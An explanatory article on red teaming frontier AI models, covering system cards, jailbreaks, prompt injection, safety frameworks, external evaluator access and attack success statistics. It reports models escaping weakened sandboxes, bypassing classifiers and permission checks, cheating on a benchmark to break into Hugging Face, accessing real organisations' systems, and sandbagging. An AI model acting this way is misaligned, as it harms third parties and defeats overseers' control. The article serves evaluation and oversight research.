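# Red-team findings in frontier AI system cards and in the rules for releasing models

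## What red-team findings and system cards are

In artificial intelligence, red teaming means deliberately attacking or probing a system to find harmful capabilities, failures or weak safeguards. The phrase comes from military and computer-security exercises in which one team plays the enemy. Companies that build frontier models (the most capable models of their time) usually red-team them before release. They publish part of what they find in a system card, which some developers call a model card. This document comes out with the model and reports its tests, risks and safeguards. A safeguard is any measure against misuse or misbehaviour, such as training a model to refuse certain requests, monitoring how customers use it, or giving access only to vetted people.

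A common starting point for defining red teaming is the 2023 US executive order on AI, which also required developers of the most powerful models to report red-team results to the government. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, quote the order's definition, "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Dedicated teams usually do the work using adversarial methods, often under controlled conditions and with the developer's cooperation. The flaws they look for include harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour, limitations of the system, and risks from misuse. A red-team finding can therefore be misbehaviour that occurs without an attacker, as well as misbehaviour that a tester provokes by tricking the system. The EU's AI Act refers instead to adversarial testing and gives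 red teaming as an example.

The tester may be a person typing prompts, a program generating them in bulk, or both. Some testers work for the developer, and the rest are external evaluators, who may belong to a company, a non-profit or a government institute.

Red-teamers test three separate things: what the model can do with its safeguards off, whether the safeguards hold under attack, and how the model behaves when nobody asks it to misbehave. A good result on one doesn't imply a good result on the others. For example, a model can have little dangerous knowledge but be easy to trick, or refuse every dangerous request and still delete a customer's files.

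### What the model can do with its safeguards off

Testers can't tell from a model's refusal to discuss a pathogen how much information about it the model could provide. They therefore often work with a helpful-only model, a version with its refusal training reduced or removed.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 contains a typical finding. Specialists in chemical and biological defence, virology and biosecurity developed catastrophic scenarios with a helpful-only version of the model, then rated its uplift, meaning how much more it helps a person than existing tools do. A score of 0 meant nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search, 2 meant specific information that saves an expert meaningful time, and 4 meant insights that few experts in the world could supply. The biology experts gave a median of 2. Two chemistry experts found the model comparable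 to a knowledgeable expert, but a third gave it 0, which suggests that a small panel's result depends a good deal on who is on it.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, object that red-team reports rarely include a baseline, a measurement of what motivated people achieve without the model. They propose a ratio, U = (performance of people with the model) ÷ (performance of people with conventional tools alone), where 1 means no uplift and 5 means a fivefold gain. Anthropic's scale leaves that comparison to each expert's judgement. A later exercise came closer to a baseline by having graders estimate how long it would have taken to reproduce the participants' work without Mythos 5.2. They estimated 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with an earlier model, Opus 5.5, according to results quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a system card review in Zvi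 Mowshowitz's newsletter.

Tests on helpful-only models could also underestimate capability. Anthropic found that its helpful-only model still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of dangerous biology tasks, and that some of its errors, such as giving doses that turned out to be guesses, may be worse than the ordinary model's.

### Whether the safeguards hold under attack

Here the testers leave the safeguards on and try to get past them. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model so that it does what its safeguards should prevent. Many jailbreaks work for one narrow request, but a universal jailbreak unlocks a wide range of blocked behaviour, so many people can use one person's discovery for many purposes. Mowshowitz's *GPT 5.5* quotes OpenAI's announcement of a bug bounty under which selected researchers could submit universal jailbreaks.

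In a prompt injection, an attacker tries to make an AI agent act against its user by hiding instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page or an email. The risk grows as agents get permission to browse, buy things and send messages.

Refusal training is one defence against such attacks. Another is a classifier, a smaller system that checks requests or outputs and blocks any it judges dangerous. Anthropic uses classifiers to sell one model in two forms. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) explains that the widely available Fable 5.2 has classifiers that block penetration testing, exploit writing and most biology research, and that an older Claude model answers those requests instead. Vetted organisations can get Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model with looser safeguards. An attack on Fable is partly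 an attack on its classifiers, so testers may learn little about the underlying model from the result.

The software around a model can change red-team results, as The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* shows for another Claude model. Anthropic ran prompt injections against Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 test scenarios. The attack success rate (the share of attacks that succeed) was zero with Auto Mode on, a protective layer that scans incoming data for hidden instructions and separately blocks dangerous actions. With Auto Mode off, the rate was 3.7 per cent, worse than the 0.93 per cent of Sonnet 5, another Claude model. The zero therefore applies to Opus 5 combined with Auto Mode, and a company that builds its own agent on Opus 5 without such a layer should expect the higher rate or a different one.

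Other results in this category are failed searches. Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, and reported the same for Claude Opus 5.5 in its *System Card* (2026). Such a result is stronger evidence the longer and harder people searched.

### How the model behaves when nobody asks it to misbehave

In 2024, red teamers talking to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that could converse by voice, found that it sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's voice. Nobody had asked it to, and there was no safeguard to bypass. Ahmad and colleagues list this among the risks that appear when a model gains a new ability.

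The later findings concern agents that overstep their permissions. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 in more than 1,800 scenarios in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep a program from reaching anything outside it. The company had deliberately weakened the sandbox, and most of the tasks had no solution inside it. According to Help Net Security, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 per cent and Mythos 5 in 39 per cent. These percentages are useful for comparing the models, but they do not predict how often a model breaks out in ordinary work, where most tasks have a legitimate solution. When Anthropic monitored ordinary work, it found that Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, or started sub-agents with the checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the monitored completions.

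Some findings of this sort emerge only when people reread old logs. After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Anthropic reviewed the transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Anthropic has since raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

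One weakness of tests of unprompted behaviour is that the model may recognise them as tests. Outputs from Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion of being tested more often than those from any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic concedes that this makes the two models' behaviour in real use harder to predict.

### How a finding comes to matter for a release

Developers act on capability findings through a safety framework, a published policy that links levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards. A capability threshold is the level at which the policy requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's policy is the Preparedness Framework. It sorts models into tiers, which determine the controls OpenAI must have in place before it develops a model further or deploys it, according to Rediff's *New AI Models From Tech Giants Raise Safety Concerns* (2026). OpenAI treated its GPT-5.6 models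 as "High" in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk. Its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, was the first to reach "Critical" in cybersecurity, and OpenAI delayed parts of the release by several weeks to build stronger protections.

Anthropic's equivalent is the Responsible Scaling Policy. Its CB-1 threshold covers models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. CB-2 covers models that could stand in for the few specialists able to develop new ones. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2 for the kinds of reasons a red teamer might record: it had few novel ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and made mistakes that only an expert would catch. Mowshowitz agreed when Anthropic reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.2, but complained that nobody outside the company can tell what higher number would have changed it.

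### Where system cards come from

In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, short documents that accompany a trained model and describe its intended uses and how well it performs, including for different groups of people. *The Claude 4 System Card is a Wild Read* compares the idea to a nutrition label and complains that competition has since led developers to leave out most detail about architecture and training data. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 supports the complaint, since it covers training data and process in about a page.

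The shift from "model" to "system" matches a distinction that Ahmad and colleagues draw between a model, which is the trained algorithm, and a system, which also includes the data inputs, software and interfaces through which people use it. OpenAI had made preliminary risk assessments for GPT-3 and Codex, and began external red teaming with the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. Red teamers on the DALL-E systems found a class of requests that got past the defences against sexually explicit pictures. OpenAI strengthened those defences before deployment, and published details of its red teaming in the DALL-E 2 card.

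The subject matter widened with the GPT-4 system card of March 2023, when OpenAI's testing priorities included the natural sciences, cybersecurity, and whether the model could act autonomously or seek power. By late 2024 OpenAI had also published cards for GPT-4o and o1, its first model built to reason at length before answering. In May 2025, however, Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* noted that models across the industry often launched without safety reports, and that xAI had missed its own deadline for one.

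Anthropic's 2026 system cards are very long. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, counts 319 pages for the June card. The September card for the 5.1 models has more than 200, with chapters on alignment, the model's own welfare, weapons and hacking. OpenAI's cards are shorter, and Mowshowitz called the one for GPT-5.5 stingy and doubted that its tests would catch a new problem. Vaccaro and colleagues find that red-team summaries give too little detail about method for anyone to repeat the work, a problem that length alone does not fix.

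Cards also change after publication. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 lists corrections dated two days after release, including figures labeled with the wrong model's name. OpenAI (2026) revised Astra's scores on a health benchmark after finding that it had misconfigured the test. Anyone citing a number from a card should note the version's date.

### Who reads a finding

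The people who decide on a release are the first to read a red-team finding, often while the model is still changing. They need to know whether the result crosses a threshold, how sure the testers are, and whether it applies to the version about to ship, since a flaw in an early snapshot may be gone by launch. A finding that leaves time to fix the flaw is more useful to them than a more thorough one that arrives late. Anthropic considers external evaluators' results in its launch decisions.

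Government testers need the model more than the write-up. To confirm or overturn a company's finding, they need the same version of the model, with and without safeguards, and a description of the test precise enough to rerun. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models by agreement with developers, examined the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before release. Its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department. What a government learns can change a launch. OpenAI previewed the GPT-5.6 models for the US government and, at the government's request, released them first to a small group of trusted partners.

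A regulator has to judge whether a company met its obligations, so the record of the testing matters as much as the finding. That record includes who tested which version, when, by what procedure, and what the company did about the result. Anthropic keeps a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for this purpose, covering California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Companies that sign the EU code also give the EU AI Office a safety and security report on each model, called a Model Report.

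Everyone else, from customers to independent researchers, usually has only the card. They cannot expect it to include the working details of an attack, because those would also help attackers. They do need to know what the testers tried, for how long and against which version, to compare one model with another. Comparison is already hard because companies run different tests, and Mowshowitz would like every laboratory to run every other laboratory's tests. Until that happens, a customer comparing Opus 5's zero per cent with a rival's figure first has to check whether the rival also had a protective layer switched on.

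## Choosing what to test, who tests it and for how long

A developer planning a red-teaming campaign starts with a list of harms, drawn mostly from its safety framework. For example, a company that has promised stronger safeguards for models above a certain level of hacking ability has to test its models' hacking ability. OpenAI has two such frameworks. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that fall under laws such as the EU's AI Act and relies on legal thresholds for computing power. Its Preparedness Framework doesn't depend on those thresholds and may define catastrophic risk differently, so one framework could require tests that the other does not.

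Ahmad and colleagues describe how OpenAI turns a broad category such as "cybersecurity" into specific things to test. It uses threat modelling, which means working out who might cause what harm, and to whom. The planners consider where they expect the new model to be more capable, where earlier models broke content rules, and how people will probably use the product. They then write questions for each area, such as whether the model changes the speed, cost or expertise that a cyberattack requires. Company staff usually make the first selection of areas because they see the early results, and outside experts add to it. The areas include privacy, legal and medical advice, elections, and bias in hiring and lending, as well as catastrophic risks. For the image generator DALL-E 3, OpenAI gave more weight to misleading pictures and biased depictions of people.

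### Which version the testers get

A model keeps changing until release, so planners have to choose which version to test for each question. An early checkpoint, a copy saved partway through development, lets testers look for dangerous abilities while there is still time to change the training. It is also harder to use and less helpful than the finished model, so a poor result may be weak evidence of what the finished model can do. Testers can check refusals once the developer has added refusal training, and can check classifiers and other safeguards outside the model once those are in place. Even then, the test version may lack the account monitoring and bans that apply to real customers. Testers can examine all the safeguards together only in the released product, when the public is already using it.

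OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving biology specialists a helpful-only model before the releases of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. The specialists invented their own scenarios from start to finish, then scored how much the model would help an expert like themselves and how much it would help a novice. OpenAI also gave cybersecurity and biosecurity testers versions with and without safeguards. Some testers could read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, to look for sandbagging. A model sandbags when it underperforms on purpose because it has detected a test.

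*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by Apollo Research, an evaluation group that specialises in deceptive behaviour by AI systems, gives three reasons why testing only the last version of a model is not enough. A developer's own staff may use a model for months before release, and a misaligned model could do harm in that time. Many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. Finally, a model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

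### Who does the testing

Internal teams know how the model was built and can handle material that the developer won't show outsiders, so they can start first and often do the early probing that guides everyone else's testing. However, they are checking their employer's work, and OpenAI gives protection against "self-confirmation" as a reason for bringing in outsiders.

Hired experts can recognise a dangerous answer that a security engineer would miss, but they cost money and take time to recruit. Ahmad and colleagues expect this problem to grow, since judging a more capable model's answers takes more knowledge. People who spend their days thinking like attackers and reading harmful material can also suffer psychologically, so Ahmad and colleagues recommend mental health support, fair pay and informed consent. Early access to a model may also give a researcher an unfair advantage over rivals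 in academia or business.

Bug bounties and public competitions bring in far more people than a company could hire, and those people may try attacks its staff haven't thought of. But more people then know about any attack that works. A jailbreak that few people know about is dangerous information, so the organisers have to control who sees the submissions and when.

Automated attackers, often AI models, are cheap to rerun on each new version, and a classifier can grade the answers. People usually have to show the attackers where to start. When human testers found gaps in DALL-E 3's defences against misinformation, sexual content and self-harm imagery, OpenAI used their prompts as seeds and had GPT-4 write many more like them. A GPT-4 classifier then checked whether the system refused or adequately rewrote each request. Such methods test known weaknesses thoroughly but are less likely to find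 kinds of weakness that no seed prompt represents.

External evaluators bring their own methods and, at least in principle, have no stake in the launch. OpenAI used many of them for GPT-5. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, tested for biological risk, and Pattern Labs tested for network attacks. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do on their own, looked at sabotage and at whether the model could automate AI research. Apollo Research examined deception, and FAR.AI attacked the safeguards. CAISI and UK AISI tested both capabilities and safeguards. Microsoft's red team also took part, but it is hardly independent because Microsoft is OpenAI's largest investor.

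Some experiments are too large for outsiders to run. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI trained it further itself to learn how dangerous a malicious user could make it by doing the same. It asked external evaluators to review the method and results over several weeks. OpenAI changed the procedure in response, recorded which recommendations it had adopted, and explained why it rejected the others. Such reviewers can catch a badly designed experiment, but they still rely on the company's data.

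The instructions and access given to testers also affect the results. Ahmad and colleagues recommend open-ended instructions for finding new risks and a fixed list of threats for checking known ones. Testers who use the ordinary product see what a customer would see, while those with API access can send prompts automatically. OpenAI asks for findings in a set format that includes the exact prompt and output, the category of harm, a severity rating and notes on how the tester chose the rating. This lets the company turn a finding into a repeatable test.

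### How long outside testers have had

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by Michael Chen (writing as miclchen), compiles the published testing times from GPT-4 onward. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research, and Chen spot-checked and corrected it, so individual figures are worth checking against the original documents.

| Model and launch | Outside testers | Time before launch |
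|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Hired experts | Recruitment began about 7 months before; length of access not stated |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | Unnamed groups | "A number of weeks" |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Hired red teamers | About 2.5 months, inferred from dates |
| o1-preview and o1-mini, September 2024 | METR | 6 days and 12 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About 1 week |
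| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI's card) or 3 weeks (METR's report) |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks of work; access began 4 weeks before |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI, Apollo Research | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI; CAISI | 8 days; 1 week |
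| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI; CAISI | 3 working days; 1 week |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Chen includes only models with a published or inferable duration, so the table may not represent the industry. Testers who get access a week before launch may not test for the whole week, and the version they test may differ from the one released. Even so, the times look short. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard says that evaluating a substantially new system often takes at least 20 business days, and the EU's Code of Practice gives the same period. Of the evaluations in the table with exact dates, only GPT-5's could have reached 20 business days, and only if METR kept its access until launch day, which is unclear from the public record.

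The case of Opus 4.6 shows how a short window can limit testing. Apollo Research received one checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, and the model launched on 5 February. Apollo judged that the experiments it needed would take significant time to develop, and gave no formal assessment.

Companies have also described their testing arrangements to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI developers on safety. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI stated that outside testers of o3 had received early checkpoints as well as the final candidates for launch. A later comparison by the Future of Life Institute includes these answers:

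| Developer and model | Longest continuous access | Deepest access | Query limits | Logging of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | 2 to 3 weeks | Helpful-only or base model | Not stated | No retention on request, where feasible |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 to 5 weeks | Model with safety filters off | Caps, but higher than customers' | None, unless testers agree to share |
| xAI, Grok 4 | More than 5 weeks | Helpful-only or base model | Caps, but higher than customers' | None |
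| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Not stated | Helpful-only or base model | None | None |

Query limits matter most to automated attackers, which may need very many attempts. Logging matters because a developer that keeps an evaluator's questions could spoil the test by training the next model on them, intentionally or not. Anthropic's entry draws on its public documents, which state that external evaluators have zero-data-retention settings. The entries for Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba mention no external testing.

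xAI reported the longest access, but neither it nor Google DeepMind named its evaluators, so outsiders can't easily ask those evaluators whether the answers are accurate. The survey also covered when the testing ended. xAI and Z.ai answered that external tests were complete before staff across the company began using the model. OpenAI's finished afterwards, so they could inform the public launch but not the decision to let employees use GPT-5.

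### Who pays and who may publish

OpenAI offers to pay all its external assessors, in cash or in free use of its models, though some decline. It says that payment never depends on the result. Google DeepMind also pays its evaluators for their time. Such payments are common in auditing, but an evaluator with few possible clients has a reason to stay on good terms with each one. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC in *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that evaluators still lack a viable business model.

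Control over publication probably affects independence more than payment does. Contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 require assessors to get written approval before publishing work from pre-release tests. The contracts treat an unreleased model's outputs, and anything the assessor learns by using it, as confidential. After release, an assessor can rerun its tests on the public version and publish the results without approval, but customers deciding at launch whether to adopt the model may have only the results that OpenAI has cleared. OpenAI also has the final say over which parts of an assessor's report go into the system card.

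OpenAI says it reviews evaluators' reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and METR and Apollo Research have both published substantial reports after such a review. Reviewing for accuracy can improve a report, since an evaluator may have misunderstood how the system works, but reviewing for confidentiality is a problem. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*) that what a company considers intellectual property can overlap with what a reader needs to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions. A company's right to approve a report can also affect what the evaluator writes, even if the company never uses it, because the evaluator knows the company could refuse.

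Evaluators avoid the problem when they can get a model without asking the developer. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 as partnerships with the developers. A 2025 report on DeepSeek and Qwen, two families of Chinese models with downloadable weights, involved no company.

### Accidents during testing

A test plan also has to cover what the model could reach if something goes wrong. In a cybersecurity test, an agent gets hacking tools and a practice target, and a mistake in the network settings can expose real computers. Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) notes that models from several developers accessed external systems during testing. In the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's agents were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic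 have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The Claude incidents started in test environments that were supposed to have no internet connection.

The number of such incidents is in dispute. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has sued OpenAI and alleges 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". No court has yet tested that figure.

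In a change of practice, OpenAI afterwards let two METR staff members and a researcher from another non-profit, Redwood Research, investigate. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they initially had two days on site and ended up with six. There was so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The investigators' findings therefore deserve some caution, and a developer planning a large test with many agents should consider beforehand how anyone will read the logs. METR has since begun investigating Anthropic's incidents and proposes to examine transcripts, interview employees and study the training conditions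 that may have encouraged the behaviour.

Outside testing has also begun to move earlier in model development. Apollo Research argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier. OpenAI now plans to have METR look for misbehaviour in its largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. METR is also due to test the monitors meant to detect such behaviour.

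### Evaluators inside the companies

Work of this kind requires outsiders to see how a company trains and uses its models. METR had tried a limited version with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave it access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and shared non-public information about how staff used and monitored the models. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to go further and embed independent evaluators in the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same, with "employee-like access".

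Neither pledge settled who would control the reports. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI's principles for assessors included time for the company to fix problems before publication. Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict editorial control. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. The companies feared that evaluators might carry secrets to rivals. One proposal would have employees watch the evaluators as they worked, and another would bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

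Anthropic's first choice of evaluator was Accenture. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, leads the work. Anthropic pays for the work directly, and the two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess, a condition Accenture does not meet.

The arrangement with METR is stronger. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR had begun receiving employee-like access. Six METR staff have company computers, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic's employees can talk to them as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged material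 and details of model architecture. METR needs no approval to publish, though Anthropic can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories. METR can state publicly whether it thinks those redactions were justified.

Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes three tiers of evaluator. Those in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without permission. The top tier adds employee-like access, and only METR has these terms so far.

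OpenAI took a month longer and granted its assessors less. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. The team will examine whether training rewards models for subverting human control, whether tests can elicit this behaviour, whether it occurs in internal use, and whether a model's reasoning would reveal it. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks much like contract work.

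Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. The non-profit's staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December, reviewing the company's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended). Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI also approves which staff members come and can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce can't publish results about models that exist only inside the company. An unredacted version of the findings goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce writes that its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

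Critics focused on assessors' access to employees. Apollo Research's team can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If other employees approach the team, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. It can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. She argued that interviews matter because employees tell outsiders what the outsiders have missed.

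Employees may also be reluctant to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three people who had worked on safety, for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been the technical contact for evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI disputed their account. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

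OpenAI tells its critics that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. The Apollo Research terms usefully bar OpenAI from demanding a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz calls the pilots valuable and the partners credible, but concludes that the pilots do not meet Altman's September commitment. He is right on the published terms, though that could change because Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access.

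## Turning attack attempts into figures

Testers usually summarise the many transcripts from a campaign as an attack success rate. They calculate it either as the share of all attempts that succeeded or as the share of targets for which at least one attempt succeeded. A target is one thing the attacker wants, such as getting an agent to send out a private file in a particular scenario.

The share of attempts that succeed can be far lower than the share of scenarios broken. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 with Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan. Shade, which improves with practice, made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. Only 0.56 per cent of the attempts succeeded, but they broke 13 of the 40 scenarios, or 32.5 per cent. The two measures can also move in opposite directions. When Anthropic switched on probes, which inspect incoming material for hidden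 instructions, the share of successful attempts against Claude Mythos 5 fell from 0.45 to 0.41 per cent, while the number of broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11. Changes that small may be noise, but a company could truthfully report either the fall or the rise.

### What the rate depends on

An attack success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many tries the attacker had. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) re-examine a study by Huang and colleagues that tested two jailbreak methods on Meta's Llama 2. Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 89 per cent for their own method and 31 per cent for an established one. However, their method had 392 tries at each request and in effect needed only one to work, whereas the established method had to succeed with a single output.

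Chouldechova and colleagues also tried undisguised requests on a Llama 2 model, up to 50 times each, and the model complied at least once with 83 per cent of them. An earlier study had reported a success rate of 88 per cent for the best of 17 jailbreak methods on the same model. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different graders, but much of the success of some apparently sophisticated attacks may come from repeated attempts.

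Success rates also depend on the attacker's skill. VentureBeat reports that the testing company Promptfoo raised its jailbreak success rate against GPT-5.2 from 4.3 to 78.5 per cent by using multi-turn conversations. A fixed collection of attacks also becomes less useful as models improve. Anthropic has dropped one Gray Swan benchmark because Claude models had been at or near the best possible score for several releases. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), its latest models had also saturated the commonly used robustness tests, so the company trained a stronger automated attacker. A near-zero rate on an old benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model will resist a new attacker. Shade, however, practises on the test scenarios themselves and is not banned for repeated attempts, advantages that most real attackers lack.

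The choice of test requests can distort the attack success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at 160 supposedly harmful requests from a well-known jailbreak study and found one asking for tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten requests meant to break OpenAI's rules on political activity, they judged that answering one would clearly break the rules, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. Answers to such requests count as successful attacks, so a model can get a high rate by being helpful.

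The choice of attacks can also favour one developer's model over another's. Anthropic compared Opus 5 with its rivals on 1,130 prompt injections that had worked well across several models in a public competition. Contestants had attacked Gemini 3.1 Pro in that competition, so Anthropic warns that Gemini's result isn't directly comparable with the others. Anthropic also tested its own models without extra safeguards but reached rival models through their public services, which may have had some.

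Press reports often omit the number of attacks behind a success rate. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, which covers Gray Swan's public tracker of AI risks, reports that attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3 per cent of the time within 15 attacks. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives the same 2.3 per cent without mentioning the 15 attacks. A reader could easily mistake it for the chance that a single attack succeeds, which would make the model look easier to compromise than it is.

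### What happens over many attempts

Suppose that every attempt has the same probability p of success and that the attempts are independent, so the result of one doesn't affect the chances of another. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success (p) and the attacker makes 200 independent attempts (k), the chance that every attempt fails is 0.99^200, or about 13 per cent. The attacker therefore has about an 87 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

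Real attacks don't follow this formula closely. VentureBeat's comparison of Anthropic's and OpenAI's testing gives Claude Opus 4.5 an attack success rate of 4.7 per cent at one attempt. If attempts were independent, the rate would be 38 per cent at ten attempts and 99 per cent at a hundred, but the measured rates were 33.6 and 63 per cent. These figures come from a Gray Swan benchmark for agents that use tools, as The Decoder reports, and not from coding environments, as VentureBeat says. Anthropic's own coding tests, in which Opus 4.5 reasoned at length before acting, gave much lower rates of 0.3 per cent at one attempt and 10 per cent at 200.

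The same pattern appears across models and tests. The predictions in this table come from putting the rate per attempt into the formula.

| Model and test | Rate per attempt | Tries per target | Predicted share of targets broken | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, tool use | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, tool use | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.5, coding | 0.3% | 200 | 45% | 10% |
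| Opus 4.8, web browsing | 31.5% | 10 | 98% | 63% (81 of 129) |
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 32.5% (13 of 40) |
| Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7% (1 of 14) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, mixed agent tasks | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20% |

The formula overestimates the attacker's success every time, most likely because some targets are much harder than others. The attacker succeeds against the easy targets early and spends the remaining attempts on those where attacks rarely or never work. This effect would have to outweigh any learning from failure, which should make later attempts more successful than the first.

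In the computer-use test of Opus 5, Shade made 2,800 attempts at 14 scenarios, and about 15 attempts (0.54 per cent) succeeded. All the successes were in the same scenario. The average therefore combines a success rate of roughly 7.5 per cent per attempt in that scenario with no recorded success in the other 13.

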